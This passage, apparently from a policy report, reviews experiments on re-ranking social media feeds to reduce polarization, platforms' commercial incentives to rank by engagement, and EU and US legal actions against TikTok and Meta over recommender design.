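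Creators can cause an error in the opposite direction, because they have little reason to change their work for a version that few people see. Suppose an old ranking fills half of each feed with angry posts, and a new one reduces this to 30 per cent. A small test measures a fall of 20 percentage points. After a full launch, creators write fewer angry posts because the ranking no longer rewards them, and the share falls to 15 per cent, so the true effect is 35 points.

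Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define this error as the measured effect minus the effect of a full launch, here 20 − 35 = −15. They work at the gaming platform Roblox, which launched a new thumbnail format twice. Tests before each launch found no significant difference, but there was a gain after both. Zheng and Zhao think creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format. The paper gives no figures, and other changes may have contributed to the gains.

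Tests that favour some creators over others can also mislead, because viewers' attention is limited. Suppose two creators get 10 views each, and boosting one changes this to 12 and 8. Comparing the two suggests that the boost raises views by 50 per cent, but boosting both would leave them at 10 each. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes this kind of crowding out. The algorithms being tested can interfere with each other too. If one tries out unfamiliar videos and both train on the results, the other benefits without trying those videos itself, and the measured gap between them shrinks. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) documents such a bias in a large field experiment.

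A platform can reduce the interference by splitting viewers and creators into separate groups, so that each viewer sees only creators from their own group. But this gives everyone less to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the cost at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by giving every group the same ranking. When they cut the share of creators available to a group from 70 to 10 per cent, viewing time for new, unfamiliar content fell by 12.3 per cent. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large. In their model, if a viewer's best matches are rare outliers, the loss is approximately

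1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of the catalogue that remains and α is smaller when outliers are more extreme. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula, so a larger catalogue would not remove the cost.

For well-being, a better design might give whole universities or towns one feed or the other and survey everyone there, including people who don't use the app. This would capture much of the harm in the party example. But creators with a national audience would still have little reason to adapt, and the effective sample size would be the number of towns. With 40 towns, researchers could survey 100,000 people and still miss an effect as small as the one from leaving Facebook.

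## Field experiments with feeds ranked for social outcomes

Feeds can affect how groups feel about each other as well as how people feel about their own lives. Experiments on feelings between groups mostly measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, about the average in the largest of these experiments.

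### Ranking by agreement between groups

A simple form of bridging-based ranking takes two groups that usually disagree and scores each post by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less. Take an invented platform with 700 left-leaning and 300 right-leaning users:

| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Total approvals | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to right-wing voters | 80% | 5% | 575 | 5% |
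| Neighbours rebuilding after a flood | 55% | 50% | 535 | 50% |
| Insult to left-wing voters | 5% | 80% | 275 | 5% |

Ranking by total approval puts the insult that the larger group likes most at the top, while bridging puts the flood story there. Bridging resembles the welfare function that gives priority to the worst-off, applied to groups instead of individuals. X uses a similar idea in Community Notes, its system for adding user-written context to posts.

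Agreement between two groups doesn't make a post true or fair. People on the left and right may both enjoy an insult to an unpopular third group, and a report on a problem that affects only one side may score badly.

A new post has few reactions, so a feed has to predict its bridging score. It can use a language model to estimate how each side would respond, or look for wording that tends to accompany constructive conversation, such as signs of curiosity or respect. Researchers call both methods "bridging", although the second doesn't measure who approves of the post.

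### Changing a feed from the browser

Outside researchers can test such rankings without a platform's permission by using a browser extension. When someone opens X on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts from X's server and sends their text to the researchers' server. That server scores the posts and returns them in a new order, and the browser displays them as if X had sent them that way. The method doesn't work in phone apps. It also can't add posts that the platform didn't retrieve, unless the researchers supply them from their own collection.

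Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used the method on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked a post as polarizing if it expressed at least four. After three days with the ordinary feed, participants spent a week in one of two parallel experiments. One moved polarizing posts far down the feed, and the other added polarizing posts that fitted the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

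The preprint, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives these results:

| | Polarizing posts moved down | Polarizing posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved or added per person per day | 85 | 11 |
| Exposure to such posts, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
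| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, in degrees | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while scrolling, on a scale of 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and both come close to zero. But feelings moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers found no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

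The preprint reported no significant change in engagement, but in the published version, people with the cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they saw fewer posts but engaged with a slightly higher share of them.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the method in a longer and much larger experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit. The browser extension changed American users' feeds between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. Expert judges chose three ranking algorithms from a competition among researchers. The organisers added two based on text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded the tests of those two.

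The simplest algorithm, Uprank Bridging, ranked posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. A second version also subtracted points for hostile or manipulative language:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here covers techniques such as fearmongering, stereotyping and scapegoating. Suppose a well-argued but furious post scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.6 for toxicity, while a mild post scores 0.3 for bridging and 0 for the other two. The simple version ranks the furious post first, by 0.5 to 0.3, but the second version gives it a score of 0 and ranks the mild post first. On average, each of these algorithms moved a post by about 15 places in a batch of 50.

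The other three algorithms brought in new posts. Diverse Approval was most similar to the rule in the invented example. It used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to estimate on a scale of 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. It replaced political posts in the feed with ones that scored at least 3 for both, favouring those whose lower score was highest. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradicted expectations about the parties, such as news that Texas was producing more solar energy than California. Add News kept the existing posts and added stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics, which made up at most 15 per cent of what a person saw in a day.

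The final sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week and completed a survey. The control group had about 2,700 people, and each algorithm had between 1,300 and 1,450. The feed loaded with the same delay in every group, because a slower feed could itself have changed how much people used it.

Changes in the surveys are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the usual 5 per cent level:

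| Algorithm | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

Polarization fell slightly overall, and the drop was statistically significant for two of the algorithms. All five estimates were decreases, but the study was too small to show that any algorithm worked better than another. Diverse Approval, which ranked by predicted agreement between the parties, had the smallest estimated effect. That could be chance, or the language model may have predicted each side's tastes poorly; the researchers did not systematically check its ratings.

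The polarization index combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The evidence for a change in the whole index is stronger (p ≈ 0.02), but the researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and the result would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests. However, they did not pick this result out afterwards, since reducing polarization was the declared purpose of four of the five algorithms.

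Trust in other people rose a little. Well-being, support for political violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change. The lack of change in news knowledge is surprising for Add News, which was supposed to inform people. The effect of Add News on polarization is more credible because an earlier experiment found a similar one: polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations when Facebook users subscribed to outlets from the other side.

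Reported experience covers whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. It got slightly worse overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest this may be because news can be unpleasant and because the inserted posts came from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic therefore has the best overall record of the five, because it reduced polarization without significantly changing experience.

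Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are small in minutes but amount to about 7 to 11 per cent, because the average participant spent under nine minutes a day on the three sites combined in the browser. The rise on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximise even the time people spend there. Across the three sites combined, use fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

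The published totals for time probably describe the two Jigsaw algorithms better than all five, because the supplementary tables give the same estimates for the Jigsaw algorithms alone as for the whole set. A simple average of the five separate results would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

### Switching the whole ranking on or off

Earlier experiments changed feeds in less specific ways. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In other tests, they hid reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political adverts. The chronological feed considerably changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but none of these changes detectably affected users' political attitudes, including polarization.

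*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) criticises the study of Facebook's chronological feed. After the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the ranked feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual for part of the study. This weakens any conclusion about Facebook's normal ranking, although it doesn't show that that ranking polarizes people.

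Researchers could run a similar comparison independently on X, because its users could choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023 to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching it on for some people and off for others.

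Switching the ranking on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, against 20 per cent of those who stayed. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was viewed negatively by 41 per cent of those who switched, against 33 per cent of those who stayed. These shifts seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back, and switching it on or off did not affect polarization.

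The researchers think the accounts people follow explain the difference. X's ranking showed more posts by political activists and conservatives, and fewer by news organisations. Of the people who switched it on, 11.7 per cent followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who later switches the ranking off still follows those accounts and keeps seeing their posts. This could also explain why Meta's chronological feed had no political effect, since everyone in that study had already used the ranked feed. However, people who had chosen X's chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

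During the same election season, researchers built entire feeds on Bluesky, whose open design makes an extension unnecessary. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans. One group had a feed ranked by engagement and another had a chronological feed. The third had a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users by ranking very frequent posters lower, making toxic posts less likely to appear and favouring constructive dialogue.

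Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. The third feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. It also gave them a more accurate idea of how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. These results concern what people saw and what they believed about others, so they do not contradict the finding that X's ranking left polarization unchanged. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results are a weaker guide to other platforms.

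### Why the results differ

The results seem to differ mostly because the researchers changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the polarizing posts from participants' view, whereas switching from X's ranked feed to the chronological one reduced the share of political posts only from 50 to 47 per cent. A chronological feed still contains insults from the accounts a person follows, and a feed with fewer like-minded sources may contain more insults from the other side. Diverse Approval does not fit this explanation well, since it replaced political posts altogether and had no clear effect, but its margin of error is wide enough to allow an effect as large as that of Add News.

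The length of exposure explains less of the difference in results. Piccardi and colleagues measured an effect after one week, while Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had used their new feeds for roughly three to four months by the final survey. The one-week result suggests that an effect doesn't require long exposure. An effect due only to novelty should have faded in the longest experiment, but the published estimate combines surveys from before and after the election, so it can't show whether that happened.

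The platforms and participants differed too. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5 per cent political, which removed about a quarter of the people screened. An effect among the rest may not extend to someone who uses Facebook for family photographs. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the reduction in polarization was smaller and no longer significant among people who had not used X before the changes began. But it stayed the same when the researchers excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, so heavy users of X can't explain the reduction.

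When an experiment runs probably matters as well. The Bluesky results show that the same kind of ranking can amplify outrage about twice as much after an election as before it. X's feed in the summer of 2023 and Facebook's feed under emergency ranking in late 2020 may both have contained less hostility to remove than the feeds of autumn 2024.

Imprecise estimates may explain some of the disagreement. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that turning on X's ranking changed their combined measure of polarization and partisanship by −0.004 standard deviations. The margin of error was about ±0.035, so they could have missed a change as small as the 0.027 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

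Stray and colleagues consider their 1.5-degree result similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. However, the 2.1 degrees is the increase in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is the reduction in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. About half of the improvement in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's index came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. If the same was true of the thermometer result, warmth towards the other party rose by less than a degree.

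### Would a full launch do more?

The organisers expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted these algorithms for everyone. Their announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, gives three reasons: the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, people who become less polarized share less polarizing material, and creators would adapt to the new ranking.

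The point about phones is reasonable. Participants only had to do 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer, so many probably saw the usual feed for much of the day. If someone sees the new feed for 40 per cent of their time on social media and the effect grows in proportion, covering all their devices would make the effect 2.5 times as large. The average reduction in polarization would then rise from 0.027 to about 0.07 standard deviations. But nobody has shown that the effect is proportional. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, hiding 85 posts a day changed feelings about as much as adding 11 did.

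Less evidence supports the idea that users would spread the effect to each other. On Bluesky, engagement ranking did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared over eight weeks. A new ranking might change this behaviour over a longer period, especially if it changes whom people follow, as X's did.

Like other small tests, these experiments couldn't capture how creators would respond, which could increase the effect or undo it. A politician might stop insulting opponents, or might learn to blame immigrants for a housing shortage calmly, with a touching personal story, which the classifiers might score highly. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments, so if a platform had launched it, the main result might have been longer comments.

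The announcement also describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and "potentially compounding". The last survey took place while the extension was still running, so it can't show what would remain after the ranking changed back. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects of the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues might likewise fade or build up over time. The MySky feed on Bluesky, which grew out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, can't answer this question because its users chose to use it.

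### Whether a platform should try

One objection is that a change of 1.5 degrees in a gap of 40 is too small to matter. The researchers reply that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so the change reverses two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes the figure easier to picture but doesn't show that anyone behaves differently. Support for political violence didn't fall, and some political scientists have found little connection between disliking the other party and supporting undemocratic behaviour. But an average can hide larger changes in a few people. A reduction of 1.5 degrees could mean that one person in 20 moved by 30 degrees while the rest didn't change.

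A smaller gap may not always be an improvement either. Someone whose rating of their own party falls from 80 degrees to 70, while their rating of the other party stays at 40, counts as less polarized but likes their opponents no better. Such a drop might reflect healthy scepticism or disillusionment with politics altogether.

A more serious objection is that a company should not adjust people's political feelings. The participants in these experiments agreed to have their feeds changed, but most users of a new default ranking would not be asked, and many might never notice. The company would also have to decide which hostility is unreasonable. A post accusing a governor of stealing an election could be propaganda or an accurate warning, and a classifier given only the text may be unable to distinguish the two. Stray and colleagues say they want "to transform conflict from destructive to constructive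 forms", not eliminate it, but a classifier for moral outrage could still hide justified anger, as Vendrov and Nixon feared.

A platform that leaves its ranking alone still influences its users. X's own feed moved political opinions in 2023, and nobody had agreed to that either. Platforms therefore have to choose between kinds of influence, some of which are easier to defend than others. Ranking insults lower because readers don't want them serves those readers, even if polarization doesn't change. But a platform that keeps adjusting its feed until users feel warmer towards a party is trying to change their minds, and it could use the same method to make them feel colder.

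Giving users an accurate picture of what most people think may be a better aim than making the feed warmer. If a few extreme users write a large share of the hostile posts, limiting their reach makes that picture more accurate. The Bluesky experiment supports this, but a platform can also overcorrect. In the simulated social network of *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, engagement ranking led people to overestimate how common moralising, emotional political posts were. A bridging algorithm reduced such posts in the feed, but people then underestimated how common some of them were.

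## Business incentives and legal duties

Some harms continue because a platform can't find the cause, and others because it decides not to act. Facebook's engineers could not trace the fault that spread misinformation in 2021, and better interpretability might have helped them. But it would not have changed the company's decision to drop its plan to reduce the weight of the angry reaction, because the company already had the research and needed only to change a number.

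*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review of a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok had withheld the change from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users, including a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Companies need control groups to learn whether a safety measure works, and nobody can say whether this change would have saved him. But a company that keeps withholding a measure after it has good evidence that the measure protects people is choosing to leave the control group without that protection.

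### Why platforms rank by engagement

Platforms rank by engagement because it brings people back, as Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement*. In experiments, engagement ranking typically produces 1 to 9 per cent more daily users in the long run than a chronological feed, and 10 to 99 per cent more time spent. The real gain in daily users is probably larger, because people have more reason to visit when their friends do.

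Cunningham writes that engagement is only a means to retention, and that executives would give up a substantial amount of it for more daily users. Most listed platforms report their active users to investors, and Cunningham knows of none that reports total engagement. Individual teams still often have short-term engagement targets because engagement is easier to measure.

Companies have a commercial reason to reduce clickbait, spam and misleading headlines, which attract clicks but disappoint people. Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful but bland apples. The problem is worse for news than for jokes, because readers can judge a joke at once but usually can't tell whether a headline is true.

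Commercial and user interests are more likely to conflict over what Cunningham calls sensitive content, such as abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. This content often attracts engagement, and demoting it often reduces retention. Where it does, a company that cared only about retention would demote clickbait but not sensitive content. Some users would be content with that, since surveys often find that users view sensitive content more favourably than platforms expect, but the people it targets would not.

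Public evidence that sensitive content helps retention is limited. One academic study estimated that filtering out the most toxic 7 per cent of Facebook content reduced total consumption by 20 per cent, but Cunningham, who cites the study, considers its results odd. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, less hostile rankings only slightly changed the time people spent.

Platforms pay to reduce sensitive content. Cunningham estimates that moderation often makes up around 5 per cent of their costs, although its effect on retention is typically 0.1 per cent or less. Some executives feel a moral duty to moderate, and advertisers, app stores, journalists and regulators press them to do so. But companies also fear accusations of political bias, which makes them reluctant to be seen judging content. They therefore often demote patterns of sharing that tend to accompany hateful or false posts, although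 a classifier that combined those patterns with other clues would be more accurate.

### The platforms' defence

In *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on policy at Instagram, reject the view that companies sacrifice users' well-being for engagement. They write that Instagram aims to create value for users, not to keep them on the app as long as possible. It uses surveys to identify entertaining Reels, and it excludes sensationalist or misleading posts from recommendations however much engagement they attract. They also defend ranking, because before Instagram introduced it, people missed 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections.

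In Meta's later tests, survey signals raised both satisfaction and engagement, which supports part of this defence. But a company interested only in retention would have adopted the same measures. Better evidence of good intentions would be Meta keeping a change that made users better off but permanently reduced their use of the app.

### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer summarise the articles most relevant to recommenders:

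| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Disclose the recommender's main parameters in plain language |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including those the recommender's design creates for minors, public health and elections |
| 35 | Reduce those risks |
| 38 | Offer at least one feed that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Explain the system's design and logic to regulators who ask, and give vetted researchers the non-public data they need to study systemic risks |

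Articles 27 and 38 give users information and a choice, but a platform can comply with both without changing its default ranking. Articles 34 and 35 can reach the ranking itself. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, relied on them in three preliminary findings in 2026:

| Date | Service | Subject | Change wanted in the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Addictive design | "Adapting" it, without details |
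| July 10 | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | Making it "less engagement-oriented" |
| November 6 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" | Giving more weight to explicit preferences and no longer relying on viewing time |

In its preliminary February finding, the European Commission criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and faulted the company for disregarding how much time minors spent on the app at night (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It made similar criticisms of Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). According to NYU Tandon's *Facebook and Instagram's 'Addictive Design' May Violate European Law, EU Commission Finds*, the Commission cited a report in the Meta case which found that 66 per cent of Instagram's youth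 safety tools did not work or were too hard for young people to find.

The November case deals most directly with ranking. The European Commission explains in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told journalists that EU regulators had never directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before. Martin reports that they also said refreshing the feed helped only briefly and "Not interested" stopped working after a while. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

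The companies can contest all three findings before the Commission makes a final decision. Some lawyers may support their objections, since Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as "contestable". The Commission fined X in December 2025 in a case that did not concern ranking. It has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok gave researchers inadequate access to public data, according to European Interest's *Commission: Meta and TikTok had violated EU Digital Services Act*.

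A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Whether this deters a company depends on how much it gains by delaying changes. Suppose a safer ranking would cost a platform 1 per cent of its revenue each year, and the platform can delay the change for three years. Delay then saves 3 per cent of a year's revenue, so it is profitable unless the company thinks the chance of the maximum fine is at least 50 per cent. If the change applied only in the EU, and the EU supplied a fifth of revenue, delay would save 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, and a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine would cancel the gain.

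In September 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the KIDS Act, which would turn existing guidelines into binding rules for minors' accounts, including limits on autoplay and on endless feeds without meaningful breaks, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*. It would also ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, though a platform might still comply by adding a survey term with a tiny weight. The European Parliament and member states still have to approve the proposal, according to Smalley (2026) in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*.

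### The American settlement with Meta

On August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial in California, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general from US states and territories and the District of Columbia. Their lawsuits accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that drove minors to use them compulsively. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

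Most of the settlement's terms concern when and how long minors can use the apps. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. The main term on ranking gives users under 18 the option of a non-personalised feed. Meta must show them prompts with a clear way to turn personalisation off, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026). Parents can also require the setting, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). Meta must also keep its existing limits on what teenagers see, which affect which posts are eligible to be shown.

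Neither state's summary of the settlement lists any change to what the personalised feed optimises, and that feed remains the default. If teenagers change their settings as rarely as other users, the settlement will affect how their feeds are ranked much less than their hours of use. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that it also leaves infinite scroll unchanged.

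About $5 billion of the payment depends on rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accepting similar obligations. If they do, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its overnight block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta argues that teenagers who meet restrictions on one app move to another. This is plausible, although Meta also benefits if its competitors face the same restrictions. In the deactivation experiments, people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. Such switching is one legitimate reason for a company not to impose restrictions alone, and a rule that binds every platform removes it.

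### Court rulings and state laws

Platforms have long relied on Section 230, a federal law that gives them some protection from liability for what users post. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically shield companies from claims about how they design their products. The ruling let the state's case against Meta proceed until the settlement.

California went further than the settlement by passing a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. New York passed a similar law in 2024. An industry group challenged California's law, but a federal appeals court ruled that Meta itself had to take part in a challenge to the feed restrictions as they apply to Meta. Meta then sued in November 2025 (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025).

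The constitutional question is whether a ranking is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. A company that demotes posts it considers false or cruel may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that ranks posts only by predicted clicks. X's ranking weights could support either argument, because people chose them but they apply to predicted behaviour.

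### Enforcing duties that concern unexplained models

A regulator can establish what a feed does without knowing how the model works. For the November case, the Commission studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health specialists and design experts, and obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. One official told Martin and other journalists that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable for showing that the feed becomes repetitive. Whether the repetition harms people is a separate question. The small average benefits of leaving Facebook or Instagram don't answer it, because the Commission is mainly concerned about vulnerable users.

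Choosing a remedy is harder. Suppose a sad video scores 0.5 for predicted viewing time and 0.3 for predicted likes and shares, while a gardening video scores 0.2 for each. If TikTok removes viewing time from the formula, the sad video still ranks first, by 0.3 to 0.2. Even a model that never predicts viewing time could learn from a user's history which videos hold their attention. TikTok can make the change the Commission wants, but only a test would show whether it weakens the rabbit-hole effect.

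Explanation duties have a narrower use. Under Article 27 of the DSA, a company can accurately disclose that its feed depends on predicted replies and likes, even if nobody knows what the model has learned about the people who reply. Risk assessments can go deeper, but companies have a reason not to look too closely. TikTok identified some of the problems in its own assessments, and the Commission then faulted it for failing to analyse them properly, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is better to write less down. The DSA partly counters this by making an inadequate assessment a breach too (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). However, a regulator can punish an omission only if it knows what the company should have measured, which is obvious for minors' use at night but not for many other harms.

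### Rules on design, outcomes and access

| Kind of rule | Example | What a regulator has to check | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | No autoplay for minors by default | Whether the feature is on | It may restrict speech without improving anyone's life |
| Measured outcome | Less repeated exposure to videos about body image | What users see, or how they fare | It encourages platforms to hide lawful and helpful posts |
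| Access | An independent auditor with raw data | Whether the company cooperates | The findings may change nothing |

Design rules are the easiest to enforce, and no one has to interpret a model. But lawmakers have to guess which rules will help. When researchers gave Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of political content rose by 15 per cent and the share of political news by 40 per cent, according to Cunningham. A parent who turns off personalisation to protect a child from upsetting material might not expect that. In the United States, such rules also face the free-speech objection. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers thought the states had won concessions that courts would have struck down if a law had imposed them. Rules on autoplay or notifications are easier to defend than a ban on personalised ranking, because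 they leave the choice of posts to the platform.

Outcome rules target the harm directly and let companies find the cheapest way to reduce it. But when the outcome is exposure to a subject, they can threaten speech more than design rules do. Officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing content, and that they deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. But a company facing a large fine for showing too many videos about eating disorders could still hide videos in which people who have recovered give advice. It could also meet a numerical limit by relabelling diet videos as cooking. An outcome such as users' mood avoids both problems, but it is noisy and depends on many things besides the feed. Requiring companies to test major ranking changes for effects on well-being and report the results would be more realistic than setting a target.

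Access rules interfere least with what a platform shows, though companies can object that they expose trade secrets and users' data. Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request data, but a platform that never ran the relevant experiment has no results to hand over. The Meta settlement provides for an auditor with access to the company's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are non-binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. The settlement also creates a research foundation, to which Meta will supply data from users who consent, according to CyberInsider.

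Access is the best of these to start with, because regulators need its results to choose design rules and to know which outcomes they can measure. It would be much more useful if auditors could require new experiments as well as inspect old ones. For example, an auditor could have Meta give a random group of consenting teenagers the non-personalised feed for six months, survey them and a control group about their sleep and mood, and publish the results whatever they were.
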